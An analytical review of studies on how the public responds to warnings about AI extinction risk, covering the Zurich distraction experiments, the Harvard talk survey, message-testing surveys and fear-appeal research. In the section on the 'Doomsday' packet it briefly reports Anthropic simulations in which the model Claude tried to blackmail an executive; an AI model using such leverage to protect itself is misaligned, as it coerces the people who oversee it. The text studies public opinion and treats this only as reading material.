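Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They wrote down 69 hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them to suit the results. They used Prolific to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

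In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, the researchers asked what AI was capable of causing. They later suspected that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions. The table shows the change in average ratings among people who read the extinction headlines. A dash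 means the article gives no figure.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31, not significant |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12, not significant |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14, not significant |
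| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Without that correction, anyone who tests 69 hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold should expect three or four false positives.

The extinction headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This change is modest, but it shows that they had taken in what they read. Their ratings of present harms should have fallen too if the distraction claim were right, but six of the seven estimates were increases, of which only the one in Study 1 was significant.

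The exception is the effect the BMJ essay predicted. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, which just missed significance (corrected P = 0.051). In Study 3 the same rating rose slightly. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for Study 3 of about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a drop as large as the one in Study 2 but not a small one. Study 3 also wasn't an exact repeat. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind, whereas the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them. If the drop occurred only among British readers, Study 3 could not have detected it.

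The other main finding is that people in every group in Study 3, including the one that had just read about extinction, thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, because they were supposed to imagine that each had happened. Perhaps they couldn't quite imagine the catastrophe, or perhaps their doubts about its likelihood lowered their rating of its impact.

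In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said respondents were "much more worried about present risks". However, none of the three ratings measures worry. Someone who thinks that biased hiring software is certain and that extinction has a 5% chance might still worry more about extinction. When Seismic asked Europeans and Americans directly about concern, the results for loss of control and unemployment were nearly equal.

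### What five headlines can and can't show

Hoes and Gilardi chose which headlines each group read, so they can attribute differences between the groups to the headlines, which they couldn't do with a poll. Their result is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about bias.

The experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage. Participants read five short texts once and answered straight away, and a small effect might build up with repetition or fade within a day. By February 2024, Americans had also lived through almost a year of public warnings. If those warnings had already distracted people from present harms, they would have distracted all four groups equally, including the control group, and the experiments would not have detected it. The high ratings for present harms after that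 year suggest that any such effect was small.

Rating scales also let people avoid choosing between dangers. A participant can give every danger a nine, whereas newspapers and voters have to decide which issues to put first. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank the outcomes and gave them a petition to sign. These measures come closer to testing priorities, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

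### Money, experts and lawmakers' time

The Zurich experiments measured individual attitudes, so they can't show whether extinction warnings shift funding, expertise, news coverage or regulators' attention. A foundation officer could remain just as concerned about biased software and still move her budget to research on loss of control. If attention is limited but worry isn't, it is more plausible that the warnings divert institutional resources from present harms than that they make individuals worry less about those harms.

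*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) contains the most careful analysis of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It sets the claim out as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

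They found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, but ChatGPT explains the growth better than warnings do. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. Politicians had kept working on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

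Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. They also accept that companies could distract people by talking only about imaginary systems and playing down the harms of existing ones.

Their analysis makes the sweeping version of the claim hard to defend, but it relies on a handful of examples, and co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The California veto is also weaker evidence than they suggest, because the critics' complaint is about time, and legislators and campaigners had spent months on the bill before it failed.

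Several researchers have since measured what newspapers and governments pay attention to. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from English-language news in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Only about 3.5% concerned existential risks, and societal risks were the most common. So talk of extinction didn't crowd other harms out of the news over the whole period, though it may have for a few weeks in the spring of 2023, when Nature's editors were writing.

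*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents on AI, both enacted and proposed, from January 2020 to January 2026. Security, robustness and governance failures got the most coverage, while environmental harm and the devaluation of human effort got very little, so critics are right that American lawmakers have neglected some present harms. But lawmakers also neglected more speculative dangers, such as those from interactions among many AI systems, so those dangers can't have drawn attention away from the present harms. The study doesn't compare documents from before and after the spring of 2023, which would be a more direct test.

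The claim looks stronger for international bodies. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical issues that influential international initiatives discuss. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasized existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that summits naturally address global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than the loss of local habitats. That is a reasonable defence of one summit, but it is less convincing if national governments then copy its agenda.

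There is less evidence about experts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety, the field most concerned with loss of control, or ethics, which deals mainly with present harms. This doesn't show that one field has taken people from the other. To show that, the critics would need to know which field new researchers would have joined if nobody had warned of extinction.

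The biggest gap in the evidence is about funding. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) names funding as a strong influence on the split between the fields but doesn't analyse it. Individual grants don't suggest that funding for work on present harms has collapsed. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the extinction warnings had become famous. But one foundation's grants can't show what donors would have given without the warnings.

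Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for attacking AI hype, responded to the Zurich paper by saying he had been wrong that extinction warnings distract from present harms, and had concluded this more than a year earlier. He didn't think the institutional version of the distraction claim had held up either, because campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

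### Whether present harms crowd out loss of control

Present harms could also draw attention away from extinction risk. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, present harms took up most of the time. Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with harms people already feel. If worry about jobs displaces worry about loss of control, following that advice could work against campaigners whose real aim is to prevent extinction.

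Anyone could use Hoes and Gilardi's public data to test whether reading about present harms lowers concern about existential risks. One of their groups read only about present harms and then rated existential risks, so its ratings can be compared with the control group's. Their article charts the average ratings in each group but doesn't test the difference between these two groups.

Until somebody does, the closest evidence comes from studies of climate change, which also compare an immediate threat with a more distant one. The pandemic reduced people's attention to climate change but barely changed how much they worried about it. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe survey experiments in which mentioning Covid-19 or Russian aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate alone. By analogy, a campaign about jobs would probably leave people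 as afraid of losing control of AI as before, but might make them a little less willing to support policies to prevent it. The analogy is loose because Covid-19 and climate change are separate problems, while job loss and loss of control come from the same technology and sometimes the same companies.

Weber described another way a near problem could displace a distant one. In what she called the single action bias, people who worry about a risk tend to take one step against it and then stop, as if that step had ended their worry. Radiologists, similarly, often stop searching an X-ray after they find one abnormality, and miss others. A legislature that passes a law on retraining or deepfakes might likewise feel that it has dealt with AI. Nobody seems to have tested this on legislators, and Blumenthal is a small counterexample, since within ten weeks of calling job loss his biggest nightmare,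 he proposed research on AI that escapes control.

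## Experiments that gave people the argument for extinction risk

The headlines in the Zurich experiments left little room to explain how AI might end humanity. Other researchers have given people the argument in a talk, an article or a few numbered premises, and measured whether it changed their minds. Some participants were hearing the argument almost for the first time, so the results also test PauseAI's belief that most people first react with ridicule, denial and disbelief.

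### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and Yudkowsky had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the year before. He made his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

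In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People answered by choosing one of seven ranges. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The rise from 50% to 70% reported in the paper's abstract is in the median, which moved up by one range. Most people (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

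The less people had heard about the subject, the more they moved. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.)

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

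Familiarity made no significant difference to people's estimates before the talk, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with everyone else. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could better follow the objections, such as that a model trained on human writing may understand human values fairly well. But this explanation rests on only two people who lowered their estimates. A simpler explanation is that people who already knew the argument had made up their minds about it. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just heard a surprising argument might have concluded that they'd known little before.

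None of the 15 near-newcomers reacted as PauseAI would expect, but they were unusual people. They had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about a book with that title, and the audience's average estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in a 2023 survey gave an average of 16% and a median of 5%. Another 40 people at the talk answered only the survey before it, and if those who were unimpressed were more likely to skip the one after it, the results overstate the rise. The two men on stage also ran the study, though the answers were anonymous.

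### The "Doomsday" packet

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied people who had not sought out a warning. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they recruited Americans without a computer science background through Prolific between January and May 2026. They mainly tested whether people think differently about AI when articles describe it in human terms, for example by writing that a model "thinks". They found that this wording made little or no difference among the 718 people who read neutral articles.

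Another 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, a New York Times story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. The researchers dropped anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, so the remaining participants had read the articles with some care.

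These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing, so the first opinion almost certainly changed and the second very probably did. Both changes could still have been small, because a Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of a change.

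Opinions about whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and the data favoured no change by seven to one. This is evidence against job-market reframing. If readers tended to hear a warning about control as a warning about work, the packet should have made them expect AI to replace more doctors, teachers and other experts.

The result for loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising given the packet's topic. The likely reason is that the researchers asked different questions before and after people read it. The first set included mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included the stronger statement that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. A reader could therefore become more worried and still agree less with the second set. The questions about safety testing also changed, so the drop in confidence may partly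 reflect the wording. The result for the question about society is the most trustworthy because that question stayed the same. The researchers did not ask how likely extinction was.

### The first tests, in 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands, ran its first tests in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. It recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people in groups of 50 and gave each group one news article or video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears. According to *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023), participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

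The Observatory also asked people to list the three most likely causes of human extinction, before and after reading an article about AI. On average, 40% of each group added AI to their list or ranked it higher the second time. This is a poor measure of persuasion, because anyone who has just read about AI will have it in mind, whether or not they believe the article.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, and average estimates of extinction risk rose by between about 4 and 11 points. Yudkowsky's TIME article, which endorsed airstrikes on rogue data centres, produced the largest rise. Another TIME article, by Roman Yampolskiy and the Observatory's founder, Otto Barten, produced one of the smallest. Yudkowsky's extreme message therefore did not put readers off in this test, though only 50 people were shown it.

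One of the seven was a Fox News video about the White House's response to concerns about AI. Judging by its title and date, it probably showed Peter Doocy's exchange with Karine Jean-Pierre. Viewers' estimates rose by about 8 points, though their concern rose by only 0.7 on a ten-point scale, the smallest increase of any group. If the video did show that exchange, the laughter in the briefing room didn't stop viewers from taking the warning somewhat seriously.

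The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade people more. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with under two thirds for Fox News. The Fox items also did least to make people think of AI as a cause of extinction. But participants saw different material from each outlet, so the difference may come from the content. Even the two TIME articles differed in their effect, with one raising estimates more than twice as much as the other.

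### What a control group would change

The Observatory, the Harvard study and the Doomsday part of Hou's study all compared people's later answers with their own earlier ones. This design tends to overstate how much people were persuaded.

When people raise their estimate of extinction risk after hearing an argument for it, the argument may account for only part of the rise. Suppose a campaigner shows 100 volunteers a film about extinction from AI, and their average estimate of the risk goes from 20% before the film to 30% after it. She shows 100 other volunteers, chosen at random from the same pool, a film with the same title and introduction that is really about AI and music, and their average goes from 20% to 26%. The second group's estimates rise because they can guess what she hopes to hear and because being asked about extinction has made them think about it. The argument in the first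 film therefore accounts for only 4 of the 10 points.

A control group doesn't correct for who volunteers. Suppose one in five of the people she invited took part and the film moved them by 4 points, but it would have moved the rest by only 1 point. The average effect on everyone she invited would then be (0.2 × 4) + (0.8 × 1) = 1.6 points, about a sixth of what she reported.

Self-selection can also make a talk's measured effect smaller. People who arrive already convinced can't become much more worried, so the same talk might shift a less worried audience further, if they were willing to listen.

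### AI Impacts and the argument about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (AI Impacts, 2024) describes a test that did include something like the second film. AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace leads, surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or severely reduce humanity's power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

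In the main round, the real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 points on average. Across all eleven arguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and 65% didn't change it. If the arguments had no effect and people changed their answers at random, the numbers raising and lowering their estimates would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time, so even this small effect is uncertain.

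The eleventh argument was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked third from the bottom for raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments. AI Impacts took this as strong evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from noise. That may be too harsh, because a reader could reasonably find it compelling that AI will change music. But the result does show that people's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it changed their minds.

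The arguments that raised estimates of the risk most were about people, for example that AI would help more of them build dangerous technologies. Arguments about AI as a rival species or an agent with bad goals did less well. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. A likely reason, which a commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out, is that the argument mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5%. Participants' own average was 24%, so the experts may have reassured them.

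An earlier, smaller round listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in the comparison, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

Outside an experiment, anyone who hears the warning will also hear replies to it, but most studies leave the replies out. The Harvard audience heard objections and still became more worried on average, but Soares was there to answer them. On AI Impacts' page, the counterarguments came last. A reader of the post proposed adding a response to each counterargument, which would help separate the effect of a good objection from the effect of whatever people read last.

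Another way to avoid the control problem is to compare several warnings with one another. The post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about individual victims did so significantly more than stories about statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. All the participants could guess that the story was meant to worry them, so guessing can't easily explain the difference. A writer warning about extinction could still describe what happens to one family, but would have no real victims to use as examples.

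### Fear appeals

Campaigners often worry that frightening people will make them avoid the subject. The theory behind this worry comes from health research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a danger to the listener. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why these messages sometimes work and sometimes fail.

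In the model, people first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) explains that people who see both a serious threat and an effective response tend to accept the advice. People who see a serious threat but no effective response tend to reject the advice, or even do the opposite. They then deal with the fear instead of the danger, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

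A Yale experiment from 1965 shows why the second judgement matters. Researchers gave students pamphlets about tetanus, some of them frightening. The frightening ones made more students intend to get vaccinated. But only about 3% of the students who received just the warning got the injection, compared with about 28% of those who also received a map of the health centre and help planning a visit.

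The model predicts that warning people of extinction from AI without offering a remedy will lead to avoidance, because ordinary people can do very little about how companies develop AI. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) uses the same reasoning to distinguish the threats people see in AI from fear of AI, which arises when they see a threat and no way to cope with it.

The closest test is an experiment that Johanna Roniger ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic risk from AI, or no article. One article described only the dangers, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

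The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. 9% of its readers rated existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The fearful article also produced the most support for a six-month pause. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, but the differences between the three were not significant.

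Two of Roniger's findings fit the model. People who thought regulation would be effective supported it more, and this belief seemed to matter even more than fear. The effect could partly run the other way, since people who like regulation will also say that it works. She also found that Republicans saw higher risks than other Americans but were less willing to support regulation. They may doubt that a government agency would help, as the model would suggest, or they may dislike government agencies.

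Contrary to the prediction of avoidance, readers of the fearful article were slightly more likely than the control group to say that they would look for more information and talk to others about the risks, though they may not act on those intentions. The questionnaire may also have made avoidance less likely, because it went on to describe an agency and a pause, remedies that the article had left out. Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, and people found the fearful one less credible, so tone was not the only difference between them.

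Psychologists who pooled more than a hundred papers on fear appeals in 2015, covering health and other subjects, similarly found that frightening messages generally worked, and worked better with advice on what to do. But they found no conditions under which such messages backfired. The AI studies therefore support one half of the model, that efficacy helps. Nobody has properly tested the other half on AI, which would take an experiment that varied the fear and the remedy separately and checked weeks later who had avoided the subject.

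### From belief to action

Most of these studies measure only what people say they think. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, sought funding on Manifund to measure how people act. Its proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was to give people messages about different harms from AI and see who signed a petition or joined a campaign.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, reports on the lab's March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

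If the post describes the trial correctly, anger may be a better emotion to study than fear. People get angry at someone, and a company that drives up their electricity bill is an easier target than a machine that doesn't exist yet. But the index seems to rank the harms against one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that the extinction message had no effect. Measuring its effect would require comparing its readers with people who had read no message.

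People are also bad at predicting which messages they will respond to. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026), the behavioural scientist Ganga Shreedhar explains that people said they wanted gentle, polite messages about climate change. But when her team tested messages on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent ones that told people what to do got more engagement. This is a reason to be cautious about focus groups, including those in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), where participants rate messages about AI as they hear them.

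### How large the effects are and how long they last

Four of the tests asked for a probability, so their results are roughly comparable.

| Test | People | What they read, watched or heard | Change in average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 | 500 | One article or video | +6.8 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 | One article or video | +4 to +11 points |
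| AI Impacts, main round | About 500 | One short argument | +1.3 points |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | An hour of talk and discussion | +6.4 points |

AI Impacts found the smallest effect, 1.3 points, in the test with a decoy. It didn't subtract the decoy's effect from that figure, so the decoy can't explain why the effect was so small. Its participants read a few lines, while participants in the other tests had an article, a video or a whole evening. Length doesn't explain everything, though, since an hour with Soares moved the Harvard audience about as much as a single news item moved the Observatory's participants. But the Harvard audience started much higher and may have had less room to move.

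Randomized experiments with a control group give firmer evidence that warnings have some effect. Roniger found an effect, as did Hoes and Gilardi, whose extinction headlines raised ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Overall, a single warning seems to raise average worry slightly while leaving most people as worried as before.

Campaigners sometimes quote the share of people whose views changed, which looks more impressive than the average size of the change. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article. At Harvard, 60% of participants who were nearly new to the topic raised their estimates, but the average change among them was 12 points.

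None of these researchers report questioning participants again later, so it is unknown how long the effects last. In its first summary, the Existential Risk Observatory suggested that about half of the effect tends to persist. That figure seems to come from research on newspaper opinion pieces in general, which an earlier Observatory post cites for the claim that 15–20% of readers change their minds and about half of those changes last. If the same were true of AI, the rise of 6.8 points would shrink to 3.4, and some of that would still come from people saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

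Over several years, public awareness has risen far more than any of these one-off effects would suggest. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* repeats the question about the three most likely causes of extinction. The share of Americans who named AI without prompting was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026. The Observatory recruits participants online and calls the measure rough, but the trend is clear. It attributes the latest rise to faster AI progress and heavy news coverage. The people at Harvard whose views changed most had heard little about the argument before, and such people are becoming rarer, so an article that worked well in 2022 would probably change fewer minds today.

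## The 2025 message test that ranked jobs first and extinction last

Most of the experiments so far measured whether a warning changed people's minds, but a campaign also has to choose which warning to give. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 warnings in a single survey. Messages about jobs did best and those about extinction did worst. From this result and older psychological research, they concluded that campaigners who want to prevent a catastrophe should start by talking about jobs and children. The ranking is fairly clear, but it supports that advice less strongly than it first appears to.

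### How the test worked

The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages of about equal length, so that length wouldn't affect the results, on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

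The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), a method common in market research. Many people give high marks to everything when asked to rate messages, and MaxDiff avoids this by making them choose. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Respondents answered 15 questions, so they saw each message three or four times.

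A respondent who picks the most and least compelling of four messages ranks five of the six possible pairs. Suppose she sees one message each about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. She has ranked jobs above the other three and extinction below them, but we don't know whether she finds children or weapons more compelling.

The simplest way to score a message from such choices is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. With 1,063 respondents, each message in this survey appeared about 3,500 times. The other numbers in this table are invented.

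| Message | Times shown | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,500 | 1,400 | 350 | +30% |
| B | 3,500 | 875 | 875 | 0 |
| C | 3,500 | 350 | 1,400 | −30% |

Message B scores zero, which is what random choices would produce. A message that half the public loved and the other half hated would also score zero, so it helps to look at how much the answers vary. Because every question produces one best and one worst, the scores of all the messages must average about zero, so some will be negative even if every message would persuade people to act.

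### What people chose

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across its three messages | The same older group, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | Did best among people aged 25 to 34 |
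| Mental health | More often worst than best | Did best among people aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

Trippenbach and colleagues think rising living costs made job loss feel immediate to Americans that autumn. They partly attribute the strength of the children theme to two deaths that people in their focus groups kept mentioning. Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, both killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

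The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, which is slightly too strong. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but two other themes did worse among the youngest adults.

The top of the ranking also depends on which themes were tested, and this survey didn't include a message about the environment. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in Social Change Lab's British trial five months later, environmental harms came well ahead of jobs, and harms to relationships came below jobs. An environmental theme might have pushed jobs into second place in America too. Extinction came last in both countries, so its low position is a firmer finding than jobs' first place.

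### Preferring a message and being persuaded by it

MaxDiff measures how consistently people prefer one message to another, not how many people each message would persuade. Suppose a message about jobs would get 30 people in 100 to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would get 28. If everyone who compared the two found the jobs message slightly more compelling, it would win every time, and the scores would be as far apart as if the extinction message persuaded nobody.

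The method also relies on people knowing what persuades them. In the AI Impacts experiment, readers rated an argument about AI and music as one of the most compelling reasons to fear for humanity's future, though it did little to change their estimates of the risk. If people misjudge how much an argument they have just read persuaded them, their guesses about what would get them to write to a politician deserve some caution.

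To learn whether extinction messages work, researchers would need to give each person one message, give a control group none, and count who acts. Social Change Lab planned a similar study with eight groups, but in its Manifund proposal it named one way the project could fail: messages might work in a survey but not outside it. A cheaper improvement would be to keep MaxDiff and ask, after each set of four messages, whether any of them would make the respondent do something, which would show where on the scale a message stops being worth sending.

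There is some evidence that a low-ranked theme can persuade. Kestin and Soares report that after their evening at Harvard, 96% of respondents agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority. But these respondents were willing to spend an hour on the subject, and many had arrived worried. Most of the public will only ever see a sentence or two, as in an advertisement, so the MaxDiff test is closer to how they will encounter the message than the Harvard event, which was more like a conversation.

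### Three messages are a small sample

A thousand respondents are enough to rank these 18 messages with reasonable precision. But the conclusion is about themes, and each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower its theme's ranking.

This happened to the mental health theme. People disliked one of its messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," so much that the theme's average was negative. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the average would have been zero without it. If the theme's three messages averaged −10%, for example, that one must have scored −30%.

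One or all three of the extinction messages might have had a similar problem. There are many ways to say that AI could end humanity, such as describing how it might happen or naming experts who fear it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that theme matters more than technique, because jobs and children did well however they were presented. But they acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages and that campaigners will need to keep testing.

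In the 2025 survey, messages about jobs and children did better when they stated the risk plainly than when they told an emotionally vivid story. Yet *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found that stories about individual victims worked better than statistics. The most likely reason for the difference is length. Participants in that study read a whole story, and it is hard to make anyone care about a stranger in one sentence. Also, one study measured changes in concern and the other measured preferences.

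The focus groups give a separate reason to doubt that jobs are the best theme for a campaign. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about AI and jobs could therefore persuade someone to enroll in a course without helping the campaign. Children may be a better theme, because few people think a 14-year-old should have to protect himself from a chatbot.

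### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak. The first is terror management theory, according to which people control their fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's values. Reminding people of death should therefore make them defend those values more strongly.

In a 1989 experiment, psychologists gave 22 Arizona judges a questionnaire that asked half of them to write about their own deaths. The judges then set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Those who had written about death set it at $455 on average, and the others at $50. Researchers later ran hundreds of similar experiments and reported an effect in most of them.

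Many Labs 4, a large replication project, later repeated another classic experiment on the theory. Participants wrote about either dying or watching television, then read one essay that praised the United States and one that criticized it. According to the theory, those who wrote about death should have favoured the patriotic author more strongly. The project found no such effect among the 1,550 participants, from 17 laboratories, who remained after exclusions. Some laboratories had designed their procedures with advice from the theory's originators, but this made no difference.

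Defenders of the theory replied that the team had departed from its own plan by including laboratories with too few participants, and that the effect appeared among the advised laboratories once these were left out. Other researchers then reanalysed the data under many rules about whom to include, and found little support for an effect under most of them. Trippenbach and colleagues present mortality avoidance as a well-established principle, but the experimental effect behind it is now in serious doubt. One failed replication can't refute the whole theory, though, because it makes many other predictions.

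Even if the effect is real, it doesn't obviously apply to AI. The judges became harsher towards someone who had broken the rules, which is different from ignoring a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring from other fields and lack direct experimental evidence about AI. The existing evidence points the other way. In the University of Zurich experiments, texts about existential threats made people take those threats more seriously, and Roniger's frightening article made readers slightly more willing to look for information.

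The ranking also fits poorly with the explanation that reminders of death make people turn away. People in the focus groups associated the children theme with two dead teenagers, and weapons of mass destruction exist to kill people in large numbers, yet these two themes finished second and third.

### Underestimating growth

The next explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had gone from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. About two thirds of people guessed less than a tenth of that. Later studies found the same bias in highly educated people, including some who knew about it.

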